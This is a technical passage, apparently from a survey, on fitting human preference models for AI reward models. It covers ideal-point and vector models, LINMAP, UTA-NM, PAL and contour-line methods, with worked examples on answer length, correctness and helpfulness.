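The last column comes from isotonic regression, which finds the least-squares fit among all monotone functions. On the raw scores, the longest answer dominates the answer of length 2, yet the rater scores it two points lower. The constrained fit can't decrease after the peak, so it gives every length from 1 to 4 the same score. A weighted sum fits the ratings even less well. Because they are symmetric around length 2, its best weight on length is zero, and it gives all five answers 2.3.

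The problem also affects correctness. An answer with a correctness of 4 and a length of 4 gets an overall rating of 2, while one with a correctness of 3 and a length of 2 gets 3.5. The overlong answer has higher raw scores on both attributes, so a Pareto constraint requires the model to score it at least as high as the other, despite its lower overall rating.

Replacing length with length value solves both problems. The two answers become (4, 0) and (3, 4), which are incomparable, so the constraint allows either order. Among the five equally correct answers, the one of length 2 now dominates the rest, which matches the rater's scores. The average of correctness and length value is a monotone aggregator and reproduces every rating exactly.

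### Ideal points and the vector model

Van Deun, Groenen and Delbeke (2005), in *VIPSCAL*, contrast two models of how people rank items. In the vector model, liking keeps rising in one direction, as it does in a weighted sum. In the ideal-point model, which the psychologist Clyde Coombs proposed in 1950, each person has a favourite position among the attributes and likes items less the further they are from it. If wⱼ is the weight of attribute j and aⱼ is its ideal level, the squared distance of option x from the ideal point is

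s(x) = Σ wⱼ (xⱼ − aⱼ)²,

and the person prefers the option with the smaller s.

The vector model is the limit of the ideal-point model as the ideal point moves away. Let the ideal point recede in a fixed direction u, so that aⱼ = t × uⱼ and t grows. Expanding the squares and dividing by 2t gives the lead of option x over option y:

(s(y) − s(x)) / 2t = Σ wⱼuⱼ(xⱼ − yⱼ) − (1/2t) × Σ wⱼ(xⱼ² − yⱼ²).

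The last term shrinks to zero as t grows, leaving the difference between two weighted sums with weights wⱼuⱼ, which is the vector model.

The distance model is monotone in the raw scores, so that more is always better, whenever each ideal level lies at or above the top of its scale, even if it is finite. For example, if a rater's ideal length is 6 and the scale stops at 4, every extra point of length brings an answer closer to the ideal. Reversing the scale is enough if the ideal lies at or below the bottom, but not if it lies inside the range.

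The two models can still disagree about near ties. Van Deun and colleagues illustrate this with two companies that hire on verbal and performance intelligence. Suppose one company adds up the two scores, while the other measures distance from an ideal of (100, 100). A candidate with scores of 15 and 5.1 has a slightly higher total than a candidate with 10 and 10, but the second candidate is closer to the ideal. Both companies respect the Pareto order, because each candidate scores higher than the other on one attribute.

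The choice of distance measure also affects rankings. *Unique Preference Aggregation in Design and Decision Making* (2026) concludes that rankings by distance are unstable, because Euclidean distance, which squares the differences, and Manhattan distance, which adds up their absolute values, both gave rankings that differed from those of its own linear method. The two measures can also disagree with each other. Under Manhattan distance, an answer that misses the ideal by 0 and 3 on two attributes is closer than one that misses it by 2 and 2 (3 against 4), but under squared Euclidean distance it is further away (9 against 8). However, moving further from the ideal on any attribute increases both distances, so both measures rank an option higher if it is closer on every attribute. The objection therefore concerns trade-offs between attributes rather than the location of the peak.

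### From raw levels to degrees of preference

In the Linear Monotone Preference Model (LMPM), Vojtáš separates the ideal levels from the trade-offs. An item's raw attribute values are a point in the "data cube". A function for each attribute converts its raw value into a degree of preference between 0 and 1, which places the item in the "preference cube". A monotone aggregator then combines the degrees.

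The simplest function is triangular. For an attribute with ideal level i, it is

f(x) = (x − min) / (i − min) if x is below i, and f(x) = (max − x) / (max − i) if x is above i,

with f(i) = 1. For the length example, the degrees are 0, 0.5, 1, 0.5 and 0, which are the length values divided by 4. If i is the maximum, only the rising side remains and more is always better.

A trapezoidal function gives a degree of 1 to every level within an ideal interval. An interval from 1 to 3 suits a rater who only minds very short and very long answers. In the basic version of both functions, the degree falls to zero at each end of the scale, which is a strong assumption when the ideal is off-centre. If the ideal length is 1, lengths 0 and 4 both get zero, although 0 is one level from the ideal and 4 is three levels away. Vojtáš also allows the sloping sides to end at points other than the ends of the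 scale.

These shapes are hills, but Vojtáš also considers valleys, where the extremes are best. For example, a reader who wants either a one-line answer or a full explanation, and nothing in between, has a valley-shaped preference for length.

In LMPM, the Pareto order applies only in the preference cube. Users can have different ideal points, so the same two laptops may be ordered one way for one shopper, the opposite way for another, and be incomparable for a third. The conversion to degrees of preference can also merge items. For example, lengths of 1 and 3 both become 0.5, and with hills on two attributes, as many as four items can end up at the same point. Modeling a rater who slightly prefers the shorter of two such answers requires a hill with unequal sides. After the conversion, contour lines that join equally liked options can show the trade-offs.

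*Monotonization of User Preferences* (2015) suggests a way to check the conversion. It calls a preference monotonizable if a monotone model is sufficient once each attribute's values have been put in order. The check measures how often the user's ratings or purchases agree with the order in pairs where one item dominates the other. The paper applies this to data from an online shop and from the film site MovieLens. In the length example, the five answers form ten pairs, all comparable on raw length. The rater agrees with the raw order on four pairs, reverses it on four and rates both answers equally on two. After the conversion, no reversals remain.

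Some preferences fail this check however the attributes are converted. Suppose a rater wants a length of 1 for easy questions and 3 for hard ones, and difficulty is another attribute. A conversion must rank lengths 1 and 3 the same way for all questions, so it will be wrong for some. A reward model would need an ideal length that depends on the prompt, much as ArmoRM's weights depend on it.

Data can also pass the check only because the conversion is too flexible. If no two answers have the same number of words, a function can map each answer's word count to that answer's rating. The data then look perfectly monotone, but the function is no use for predicting the ratings of new answers.

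### Searching for a peak in ratings

*Learning user preferences from user ratings in a web environment* (Eckhardt, 2010) uses the same two steps to recommend products, and estimates each attribute's curve from a small number of ratings. For numerical attributes such as price, the curve can be a straight line, a quadratic or a peak made of two straight lines.

The peak search tries every value as a candidate peak. For each one, it fits one line to the ratings on the lower side and another to those on the upper side, then keeps the candidate with the best fit. In the length example, a split at 2 gives lines with slopes of 1 and −1 that fit the ratings with no error. Eckhardt says the search takes a lot of computation because every candidate requires two new fits.

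The search looks at one attribute at a time, which is a bigger problem than its cost. Suppose a rater cares only about correctness, and the medium-length answers in the sample happen to be the most correct. The ratings will rise and then fall with length, so the search will find an ideal length even though the rater doesn't have one. Fitting all the attributes together can separate the effects of length and correctness if the sample contains enough answers that are long and correct or short and wrong.

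### LINMAP: ideal points from comparisons

Srinivasan and Shocker (1973), in *Linear Programming Techniques for Multidimensional Analysis of Preferences*, present LINMAP, a method that estimates one person's ideal point and attribute weights. It takes each option's attribute scores as given and needs only comparisons between options from the person. It fits all attributes together using linear programming, which finds the best value of a linear formula subject to linear constraints.

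Suppose the person preferred option k to option l. The model agrees if s(k) is no larger than s(l). Otherwise its error on that pair is s(k) − s(l). LINMAP chooses the weights and the ideal point that make the total error as small as possible:

minimise Σ zₖₗ, subject to zₖₗ ≥ s(k) − s(l) and zₖₗ ≥ 0 for every comparison.

Setting every weight to zero would make all distances zero and remove all error. To rule this out, another constraint requires the sum of s(l) − s(k) over all comparisons to reach a fixed positive number.

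The formula for s multiplies unknown weights by unknown ideal levels, which linear programming can't handle directly. Razavi Hajiagha, Hashemi and colleagues (2012), in *Extensions of LINMAP model for multi criteria decision making with grey numbers*, lay out the substitution that gets round this. Define vⱼ = wⱼaⱼ. The difference between two distances is then

s(k) − s(l) = Σ wⱼ(xₖⱼ² − xₗⱼ²) − 2 × Σ vⱼ(xₖⱼ − xₗⱼ),

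which is linear in the unknowns w and v. After solving the program, the analyst recovers each ideal level as aⱼ = vⱼ / wⱼ.

This form includes the vector model. If wⱼ is zero, the squared term disappears, and if vⱼ is also positive, more of attribute j is always better. Srinivasan and Shocker also let the analyst allow negative weights. With a negative weight, preference increases with distance from aⱼ, so aⱼ is the worst level.

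For a single attribute, each comparison shows which side of the midpoint between two levels a rater's ideal is on. If a rater prefers length 2 to length 4, the ideal is at most 3. If the same rater prefers 2 to 0, it is at least 1. Preferring 1 to 4 and 3 to 0 narrows the range to between 1.5 and 2.5. On a five-level scale, neighboring midpoints are half a level apart, so even consistent choices narrow the ideal only to a range half a level wide, unless the rater declares a tie.

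Srinivasan and Shocker report that, in computational tests, LINMAP on average recovered the true ideal point and weights, and still did so satisfactorily when about 20 percent of the comparisons were wrong. This is encouraging for using LINMAP with inconsistent raters, but the tests all had a true ideal point to recover.

Results from small datasets are less reassuring. Razavi Hajiagha and colleagues extend LINMAP to scores given as ranges, with an objective that maximises agreement instead of minimising error. One of their examples ranks five market sectors on four attributes using four comparisons, which are far too few to determine four weights and four ideal levels. They treat market growth as an attribute where more is better, and its converted scores run from about 0.18 to 0.45. Yet its fitted ideal level is 0, below every sector's score, so less growth counts as better across the data.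 For structural risk, converted so that higher means safer, the ideal is 2.04, although no sector scores above 0.85. The fitted ranking also reverses two of the four comparisons it was fitted to, each by a margin of 0.003.

### UTA-NM: value curves of any shape

An ideal-point model allows only one peak or valley per attribute, which must be symmetric. Methods in the UTA family are more flexible. They start from a person's ranking of some options and search for a value curve for each attribute so that the summed values reproduce the ranking. *Best-Worst Disaggregation* (2024) describes this as deriving weights and value functions from overall judgements.

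Each curve consists of straight segments. Let wⱼₘ be the rise in value over segment m of attribute j. *Improving preference disaggregation in multicriteria decision making* (2023) gives the linear program for a standard version, UTASTAR:

- minimise the sum of the errors σ⁺ and σ⁻, which raise or lower an option's value to make it fit the ranking;
- make each option's corrected value exceed that of the next option by at least a small margin δ, or equal it if the person ranked the two level;
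- make all the rises add up to 1;
- require every wⱼₘ ≥ 0.

The last line is a Pareto constraint. Every curve must rise or stay flat, so the total is monotone in the raw attributes.

In *UTA*, Kliegr removes that line to produce UTA-NM ("non-monotonic"). Curves can now fall as well as rise, which lets them fit noise. To discourage this, the program minimises the errors plus a penalty for each point where a curve switches between rising and falling. By setting the size of the penalty, the analyst decides how much extra error to accept for a simpler curve.

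Counting these turns requires binary variables that record whether each segment rises or falls. Finding the best and worst level of each attribute requires more of these variables, because those levels are no longer at the ends of the scale. The variables make UTA-NM slow. On an example with five options and three attributes, it took 40 seconds, while UTASTAR took less than one.

In that example, a woman ranks five possible partners. She prefers higher levels of looks and wittiness, but the middle level of sport (2).

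| Attribute | John (ranked 1st) | Ashley (2nd) | Peter (3rd) | Martin (4th) | Stan (5th) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looks (0–3) | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Wittiness (0–3) | 1 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Sport (0–4) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

UTASTAR can't reproduce this ranking, which places Stan below Martin. Stan matches Martin on looks and wittiness and is sportier, so no monotone model can put him strictly lower. UTASTAR's total error was 0.15. An older method by Despotis and Zopounidis, which needs the location of each peak as input, reduced the error to 0.1. UTA-NM reached zero error without that input.

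It did so by making two of the three curves fall throughout. At least one of those must have been for looks or wittiness, though the woman was known to prefer more of both. The penalty didn't prevent this because it counts turns, and a curve that only falls has none. When Kliegr fixed the value of each attribute's lowest level at zero, which rules out such curves, UTA-NM still reached zero error, with one turn.

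However, no model that reflects the woman's preferences could reach zero error, because her ranking contradicts them. Peter is better-looking and wittier than Ashley and has the ideal level of sport, but she ranked Ashley above him. Any sum of curves that reproduces this must have at least one curve that goes in the wrong direction somewhere, so a perfect fit was a warning sign here. The method that was given the peak had an error left over because it kept the directions right.

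Kliegr discusses the same ambiguity in a study of freight managers at Belgian companies, who ranked transport options described by six attributes, such as cost and reliability. Monotone curves didn't fully reproduce any of the managers' rankings that the study presented, but the imperfect fit alone doesn't show why. Some managers may have had ideal levels for some attributes, in which case a non-monotone model would help. Or they may have ranked inconsistently because there were too many options, in which case the model's extra freedom would only lead to overfitting.

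Eckhardt combined the two approaches by first searching for each attribute's curve, then giving UTA-NM the converted scores. Users therefore don't have to state an order for attributes such as screen size, where no single order suits everyone.

### PAL: ideal points for raters who differ

All these methods need attribute scores. *PAL* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) applies the ideal-point idea to reward models without them. A neural network places each answer in a space that it learns from comparisons, and each user has an ideal point in the same space. The probability that a user chooses one answer over another depends on the difference between the two answers' squared distances from that user's ideal point. With the usual logistic curve, this is the Bradley-Terry model with the negative squared distance as the reward.

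Learning a separate ideal point for every user would take a great deal of data. PAL instead learns K prototype points that all users share, and gives each user a mixture of them:

a = w₁p₁ + … + wₖpₖ, with non-negative weights that sum to one.

A second version, PAL-B, replaces the ideal point with a direction that depends on the prompt, and scores each answer by how well it aligns with that direction. Because the answers all lie on a sphere, ranking them by alignment is the same as ranking them by distance from a point. Most of the paper's headline results come from PAL-B.

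Because the prototypes are shared, PAL can add a new user with only a few comparisons. It keeps the network and prototypes fixed and estimates only the user's K weights. Chen and colleagues prove that, with enough users in the training data, the number of comparisons needed from each user grows roughly with K rather than with the much larger number of dimensions in the language model's representation.

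The experiment used summaries of Reddit posts. It compared PAL-B with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model, and with two personalised versions of DPO. PAL-B used two prototypes and ten comparisons from each new user.

| Method | Accuracy for known users | Accuracy for new users |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 58.9 | 55.4 |
| Personalised DPO, individual | 91.0 | 55.3 |
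| Personalised DPO, five clusters | 91.1 | 54.6 |
| PAL-B, small network | 79.5 | 74.7 |
| PAL-B, large network | 92.8 | 91.6 |

The improvement for new users is large, but the artificial preferences made the task easier. A majority of users always preferred the longer summary, a minority always preferred the shorter one, and neither group preferred a length in between. The test therefore shows only that PAL can learn which direction each user prefers. That matters for the Pareto order too, since a single constraint on length would be wrong for one of the groups.

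Results on images were similar when the researchers built in disagreement. They added colour filters to pictures, with one group of users preferring red tones and another blue. PAL reached 95.2 percent accuracy, compared with 75.4 percent for a model with a single shared preference. On real choices from the Pick-a-Pic collection, PAL-B scored 70.5 percent and PickScore, a much larger model, scored 68.0. Chen and colleagues note that PAL beats the earlier models on such data even with one prototype, so the gain there does not depend on personal ideal points. They suspect that strict instructions to raters had already removed most of the disagreement.

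PAL's coordinates are not rated attributes, so attribute dominance doesn't apply to them. No coordinate stands for correctness or length, and neither direction along a coordinate is better. Whether one answer is closer to the ideal than another on every coordinate also depends on how the axes are drawn. Suppose one answer is off by (1, 0) and another by (1, 1). The first is at least as close on both coordinates. Rotating the space by 45 degrees changes these gaps to about (0.7, 0.7) and (0, 1.4), so each answer is now closer on one coordinate, although every distance and every prediction stays the same. A developer who wants a Pareto constraint therefore still needs named attributes.

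### How ideal points go wrong

When there is too little data around a peak, its location can't be estimated reliably. Suppose a rater's ideal length is 2 but the data contain only lengths 0, 1 and 2. The rater always picks the longer answer, so LINMAP can establish only that the ideal is above 1.5, and an ideal of 2 fits as well as an ideal of 20. A monotone model also fits these choices perfectly, but it scores lengths 3 and 4 at least as high as length 2. Training a language model on those scores would push it towards lengths that the reward model's data don't cover.

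When raters have different peaks, pooling their ratings can produce a curve that matches none of them. If one rater's ideal length is 1, another's is 3, and both have triangular curves, their average is two thirds at lengths 1, 2 and 3 and zero at the ends of the scale. This trapezoid would fit someone who is indifferent between those three lengths, but each rater has only one ideal. If their liking falls with squared distance instead, the average has a single peak at 2, which is neither rater's favourite. PAL's mixtures avoid this averaging, but they require a user's ideal point to lie between the prototypes, so PAL can't represent someone whose tastes are more extreme than all of them.

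PAL estimates the positions of items and people together. Van Deun and colleagues note that older methods that did this often produced "degenerate" solutions on real data, which fit well but were meaningless. For example, a solution might place all the items in a circle around a cluster of people. Van Deun and colleagues tried several models on six real datasets. When they used only the order of the rankings, none of the pure vector solutions was interpretable. An ideal-point model that kept people's positions from drifting far away gave interpretable solutions for all six datasets, but only when fitting began from a carefully chosen starting point.

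Noise can also create a peak. If a rater doesn't care about an attribute, random variation is equally likely to give any of five levels the highest average rating. Three of those levels are in the interior, so a search for the best level will find a false peak 60 percent of the time. Eckhardt's smallest training sets have five rated items, so one of the two lines may be fitted to only two points and match them perfectly. A peak is credible only if it also predicts ratings that weren't used to find it.

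When an attribute has an obvious direction, it is safer not to search for a turning point. For correctness, a developer could keep UTASTAR's requirement that the converted score never falls as the rating rises, and allow a turning point only for length. Otherwise, a few careless ratings could put the peak for correctness at 3 out of 4. A Pareto constraint on the converted scores would then prevent the model from ever scoring a fully correct answer above an otherwise identical one rated 3.

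## Fitting trade-offs by drawing contour lines

Once each attribute runs from worse to better, the next step is to find how much of one attribute a rater would give up for more of another. With only two attributes, an analyst can show this trade-off on a chart by plotting each option as a point and drawing contour lines through points that the rater scores equally, just as a contour line on a map joins places of equal height. Economists call these lines indifference curves.

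### What the slope and shape mean

For a rater who gives helpfulness a weight of two thirds, answers A (3, 4) and C (4, 2) tie, so they lie on the same contour line. Its slope is −2, and the size of the slope is the trade-off, two points of correctness for one of helpfulness. For any smooth aggregator t, the slope depends on what a small gain in each attribute is worth:

slope = −(∂t/∂x₁) / (∂t/∂x₂).

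An aggregator is strictly monotone if improving any attribute raises the score. Its contour lines must slope downward, because a line that rose to the right would give an option the same score as one that dominates it. Two contour lines can't cross, because the option at the crossing would have two scores.

With attributes on a scale from 0 to 1, four common aggregators have these contour lines:

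| Aggregator | Formula | Shape of the line | Slope | Where the 0.5 line meets the diagonal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted average | w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ | Straight | −w₁/w₂ | (0.5, 0.5) |
| Minimum | min(x₁, x₂) | An L with its corner on the diagonal | Flat or vertical | (0.5, 0.5) |
| Product "and" | x₁x₂ | A curve that bends towards (0, 0) | −x₂/x₁ | (0.71, 0.71) |
| Product "or" | x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂ | A curve that bulges away from (0, 0) | −(1 − x₂)/(1 − x₁) | (0.29, 0.29) |

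The minimum is monotone but not strictly monotone, because only the weaker attribute affects the score. With the product "and", the trade-off changes along a contour line. The points (0.4, 0.9), (0.6, 0.6) and (0.9, 0.4) all score 0.36, but the slope goes from −2.25 to −1 to −0.44, so the rater is more willing to give up an attribute when the option has more of it. The product "or" suits a rater who is satisfied by one outstanding attribute. It scores (0.9, 0) at 0.9, higher than (0.6, 0.6) at 0.84.

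A weighted average's contour lines all have the same slope, so it misorders some points when the true contour lines bend. For example, taking the minimum of two attributes ranks (0.5, 0.5) above both (0.4, 1) and (1, 0.4), which no weighted average can do. The midpoint of the last two points, (0.7, 0.7), dominates (0.5, 0.5), so at least one of the two must score above 0.5 whatever the weights. Kitch and Shah compared linear regression with their more flexible monotone method on simulated ratings from a weighted sum, a minimum and a product. Linear regression did about as well on the weighted-sum ratings and much worse on the other two.

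### Finding a single slope

Vojtáš's lecture courses on user preferences include exercises in fitting these lines with pencil and paper, so that students can later check the output of software. Each exercise has two attributes and one invented rater.

In the simplest exercise, from *Learn user preferences as a FLN-LMPM*, Vojtáš and Peška draw a line through two points with the same rating. If (0.3, 0.9) and (0.6, 0.3) are both rated 0.5, the slope is −2 and the weights are two thirds and one third. They compare two ways of estimating the ideal levels and two choices of pair, the lower-rated or the higher-rated. Both fits with the better estimate of the ideal levels beat both fits with the other, so an error in estimating those levels can matter more than how the line is drawn. They also warn that on other data the line can slope upward, which gives one attribute a negative weight. This happens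 when one of the two equally rated points dominates the other.

Vojtáš, in *Learning gLMPM*, extends the Linear Monotone Preference Model to more shapes of aggregator, and to data in which no two points share a rating. His first exercise starts from the aggregator (2x₁ + x₂)/3 and places one point on each of the lines for 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9. Six points serve for training and three for testing. The student, who is not supposed to know the aggregator, then works as follows:

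1. Estimate each attribute's ideal level and place the training points in the preference cube, where more is better on both axes.
2. Find the range of line angles that keeps the training points in the order of their ratings.
3. Take the middle of that range as the slope.
4. Place the test points, read off their scores and compare these with the true ones.

The last step finds a test point's score by following its contour line to the diagonal. This works because the line for a score of y always meets the diagonal at (y, y), a property of weighted averages that Vojtáš and Peška, in *NDBI021 User preferences*, derive from the weights summing to one.

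The second step is easier to see with numbers. Suppose the same aggregator produced these four training points:

| Point | Position | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| P | (0.2, 0.8) | 0.4 |
| Q | (0.6, 0.3) | 0.5 |
| R | (0.4, 1.0) | 0.6 |
| S | (0.9, 0.3) | 0.7 |

S is 0.5 ahead of R on the first attribute and 0.7 behind on the second. For S to score higher, w₁/w₂ must be more than 0.7/0.5 = 1.4. For R to beat Q, the ratio must be less than 0.7/0.2 = 3.5. The other incomparable pairs set looser limits. R dominates P and S dominates Q, so those pairs agree with any positive weights and don't constrain the trade-off. The contour line can therefore be at any angle between about 54 and 74 degrees. The middle angle, 64 degrees, gives a slope of −2.07, close to the true −2. With that slope, a test point at (0.3, 0.9) scores 0.495 instead of its true 0.5.

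A second method uses the ratings themselves as well as their order. It joins each training point to the point on the diagonal that matches its rating. P, for example, joins to (0.4, 0.4), which gives a slope of exactly −2. In the lecture exercise the lines agreed less closely, because the ideal levels were only estimates. The line from the point rated 0.7 sloped the wrong way. The other five sloped downward, within a much narrower range than the first method had allowed, and Vojtáš took the middle of that range. Both methods did well on the test points, the second slightly better, but the data came from a weighted average, which was also the kind of model he was fitting.

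### When the lines bend

The second exercise uses data generated with the product "or", but Vojtáš first fits a weighted average, as if he did not know how the data were generated. The training points still respect the Pareto order, but hardly any single slope keeps them in the order of their ratings. The total error on the three test points is more than 0.6.

He then drops the assumption of a fixed shape and uses only the Pareto order. A test point must score at least as high as any training point that it dominates, and no higher than any training point that dominates it. These limits leave a range of possible scores, so he draws the regions for each rating twice, once as small as the order allows and once as large. The true scores of the test points are 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9. The minimal regions give them 0.5, 0.8 and 1, a total error of 0.5. The maximal regions give 0.4, 0.4 and 0.5. He lists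 the total error for these as 0.6 in his slides, but the three errors add up to 0.7. Averaging the two sets of scores would have worked better than either, giving 0.45, 0.6 and 0.75, with a total error of 0.3.

He next assumes an "or" shape but not an exact formula. When one attribute is zero, an "or" returns the other, so the line for 0.5 has to meet the axes at 0.5. He draws a straight line from the axis through the training point rated 0.5 to the diagonal, and does the same for the other ratings. The line for 0.7 conflicts with the rest, so he discards it and spaces the missing lines for 0.6 and 0.7 evenly between those for 0.5 and 0.8. The total error falls to 0.2.

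An "and"-shaped fit works the same way but starts from the opposite edges, where one attribute is 1 and "and" returns the other. On the "or" data, its contour lines never reach the diagonal, so the fit fails. The table also includes a measure called "confidence", the share of the data that complies with the model's assumptions.

| Fit to the "or" data | Total error on three test points | Confidence |
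|---|---|---|
| Weighted average | Above 0.6 | Low |
| Minimal Pareto regions | 0.5 | High, with no violations |
| Maximal Pareto regions | 0.6 (0.7 if added correctly) | High, with no violations |
| "Or" shape | 0.2 | 5/6 |
| "And" shape | No fit | 0 |

These errors are large for scores between 0 and 1. Giving every test point the average training rating, 0.57, would have produced a total error of 0.63. With six training points, the Pareto order alone therefore helped little, while the right shape helped a lot. But he knew the data came from an "or", and with three test points, one lucky reading can change the ranking of the methods.

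In the third exercise the data come from a product "and". This time the "or"-shaped lines never reach the diagonal. The training points also contain a Pareto violation, because the point rated 0.1 dominates the point rated 0.3. The invented rater was monotone, so the error must be in the estimated ideal levels, which put at least one of the points in the wrong place. With real ratings, an analyst could easily have blamed the rater. A Pareto constraint would have forced the model to score the first point at least as high as the second, when the remedy was to correct the ideal levels.

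Two of the six training points, those rated 0.1 and 0.9, cause problems for the "and"-shaped fit, so Vojtáš leaves them out and continues with the other four. He judges that the result fits well, with rather low confidence.

### Why confidence stands beside error

That last fit shows why error alone is not enough to judge a model. An analyst can make a model look accurate by removing the points that contradict it, much as HelpSteer2 raised agreement by dropping the votes that disagreed. If the analyst also reports that only four of six points complied, readers can see that the good fit depended on leaving out the other two. A model such as the failed "and" shape has no test error to report, but its confidence of zero still shows that it doesn't fit.

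Vojtáš looks for a single measure of how usable a fit is, combining confidence, c, with error, e, expressed as a share of the largest possible error. A fit should be useless if c is 0 or e is 1. Two measures that meet this condition are the product of c and 1 − e, and the smaller of c and 1 − e. He leans towards the second because he suspects that confidence and error depend on each other, but he leaves open how to test this.

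Whether we multiply c and 1 − e or take the smaller of the two can change which fit scores higher. With true scores of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9, the largest possible total error is 2.2. The "or"-shaped fit then has c = 0.83 and 1 − e = 0.91, and the minimal Pareto regions have c = 1 and 1 − e = 0.77. Multiplying gives 0.76 for the "or" shape and 0.77 for the regions, so the regions score slightly higher. If we take the smaller value instead, the "or" shape scores higher, with 0.83 against 0.77.

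Confidence is also hard to compare between models, because their assumptions differ in strength. The Pareto regions assume only monotonicity, so most data will fit them, whereas an "or" shape requires much stronger assumptions. For the weighted average, confidence is not a share of points. It was low because the range of workable slopes was narrow, even though no point broke the Pareto order.

In a final exercise, Vojtáš draws attribute values and ratings at random. If higher values count as better on both attributes, one point dominates the other in 30 of the 45 pairs among his first ten points, and the dominated point has the higher rating in 16 of those 30. As a rough baseline, then, a rater who scores the dominated point higher in about half of such pairs provides no evidence of a monotone preference for higher values.

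### Asking indifference questions

A researcher can ask people for contour lines directly instead of inferring them from ratings. An indifference question, also called a matching question, describes two options that differ on two attributes, leaves one value blank and asks what value would make the options equally good. *Identifying two piecewise linear additive value functions from anonymous preference information*, by Auriau, Belahcène and colleagues (2026), gives an example in which one car costs €30,000 and has a range of 200 km, and the respondent names the price at which a car with a range of 400 km would be just as good. If one person answers €34,000 and another €43,000, the extra range is worth about €20 per kilometre to the first and €65 to the second.

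Each answer gives two points on one contour line. The researcher can repeat the question, starting from the last answer, and use a fixed step on one attribute to mark off steps of equal value on the other. If a rise in correctness from 0 to 1 offsets a given loss of helpfulness, and a rise from 1 to 1.5 offsets the same loss again, correctness is worth twice as much per point between 1 and 1.5 as between 0 and 1.

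Auriau and colleagues ask whether this still works when two people answer every question and nobody records who gave which answer. A retailer with two kinds of customer has a similar problem, as does a developer whose raters fall into two camps. After n questions, there are up to 2ⁿ ways to assign the answers to the two people. They prove that a finite number of questions can identify both people's preferences if each person's overall value is a sum of one curve per attribute, each curve rises in straight segments with known breakpoints, and both people answer without error.

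The breakpoints divide the chart into rectangles. Inside each rectangle every contour line is straight, so at most two questions give both people's slopes there, but not which slope belongs to which person. In the first rectangle where the two people differ, the labels can be assigned arbitrarily. The difficulty is keeping the labels consistent in the next rectangle, which the method does by asking a question that spans two neighbouring rectangles.

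Suppose helpfulness and correctness both have a breakpoint at 1, and a point of helpfulness up to that level is worth 1 to each person. Three questions are enough to extend the correctness curve:

1. Helpfulness falls from 1 to 0. How far must correctness rise from 0 to make up for it? The answers are 0.5 and 0.25, so a point of correctness is worth 2 to one person, say Ann, and 4 to the other, Ben.
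2. Helpfulness falls from 1 to 0 again, but correctness starts at 1. The answers are 1.25 and 1.5. Above the breakpoint, a point of correctness is worth 4 to one of them and 2 to the other, but it isn't clear which is which.
3. Helpfulness falls from 1 to 0.2, and correctness starts at 0.9, just below the breakpoint. The answers are 1.15 and 1.2.

In the third question each person regains some value below the breakpoint, at a known rate, and the rest above it. If the higher rate is Ann's, she regains 0.2 by reaching 1 and needs another 0.6, or 0.15 of a point, which makes her answer 1.15. The two possible assignments predict different pairs of answers:

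| Value of correctness above 1 | Ann's answer | Ben's answer |
|---|---|---|
| 4 for Ann, 2 for Ben | 1.15 | 1.20 |
| 2 for Ann, 4 for Ben | 1.30 | 1.10 |

Only the first matches. The procedure then moves on to the next segment, so the number of possibilities never grows to 2ⁿ. For two attributes with four segments each, 7 of the 16 rectangles are enough. Each additional attribute only needs to be compared with one that is already known.

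The method first looks for a rectangle where the two people make different trade-offs, because otherwise the assignment would not be unique. If they make the same trade-off in every rectangle, their preferences are identical and the names don't matter.

The additive form can't represent some preferences, even with curves of any shape. Suppose a rater scores options by the minimum of helpfulness and correctness. When helpfulness is 1, raising correctness from 3 to 4 makes no difference, so a sum of curves would have to value that step at zero. But when helpfulness is 4, the same step raises the minimum from 3 to 4, and a sum of curves can't value the step differently in the two cases. A sum of curves can represent the product "and" for scores above zero, because the logarithm of a product is a sum.

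### When answers are inconsistent

Suppose one rater says on Monday that A (3, 4) is as good as C (4, 2), and on Tuesday that B (3, 3) is as good as C. The first answer implies a slope of −2 and the second a slope of −1, so the two contour lines cross at C. Together, the answers imply that A and B are equally good, although A dominates B. No strictly monotone aggregator can fit both answers, and a weakly monotone one can fit them only if A's extra correctness adds nothing to its score.

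The same two answers could have come from two different raters, each of them consistent. As Auriau and colleagues note, one person's contour lines never cross, but different people's do. If the data don't identify the raters, crossing lines may mean two stable raters or one unstable one. It makes more sense to fit a separate aggregator to each of two stable raters, but to average out the variation of a single unstable one.

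A little of this variation is enough to make the middle-angle method fail. In the example with P, Q, R and S, swapping the two lowest ratings means that P must beat Q, which requires w₁/w₂ to be below 1.25. S must still beat R, which requires it to be above 1.4, so no slope satisfies both. Swapping the two highest ratings instead leaves a narrow range between 1.25 and 1.4, and the method returns a slope of about −1.3 instead of −2. This is in a way worse, because the mistake can't be detected from the order of the training points. Methods that minimise total error, such as LINMAP, handle this variation better.

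Identification from anonymous answers is just as sensitive to small errors. Suppose Ann answers 1.12 to the third question instead of 1.15, and Ben answers 1.25 instead of 1.2. Their answers are then a total of 0.08 away from the correct prediction and 0.07 away from the wrong one, so choosing the closer match would give each person the other's value for correctness. The error would carry into later segments, because the method calculates each slope from earlier ones. On a five-level scale such as HelpSteer2's, nobody could even give an answer like 1.15. Auriau and colleagues prove that identification is possible in principle, and leave noisy answers and groups of more than two people to later work.

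### More than two attributes

With three attributes a contour line becomes a surface, and with more it can't be drawn. Vojtáš remarks that the advantage of visual insight disappears at four attributes. Charting two attributes at a time helps only a little, because HelpSteer2's five attributes would require 10 charts and ArmoRM's nineteen would require 171. Unless the aggregator is additive, each chart would also hold only for fixed levels of the other attributes.

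Vojtáš and Peška work around this by nesting pairs. One of their examples combines four attributes as

z = (2 × (x₁ + x₂)/2 + 3 × (2x₃ + x₄)/3) / 5.

One chart combines the first two attributes into a score, a second does the same for the last two, and a third combines the two scores into a total. For example, the third chart turns pair scores of 0.6 and 0.9 into a total of 0.78. Nesting monotone aggregators gives a monotone aggregator, so the construction respects the Pareto order. But it assumes that the trade-off between the first two attributes never depends on the other two. If length and helpfulness form one pair and correctness belongs to the other, the model cannot represent a rater who accepts a longer answer in exchange for more helpfulness only when the answer is correct. Such a model is also harder to learn than to use, because raters judge the whole answer and not each pair of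 attributes.

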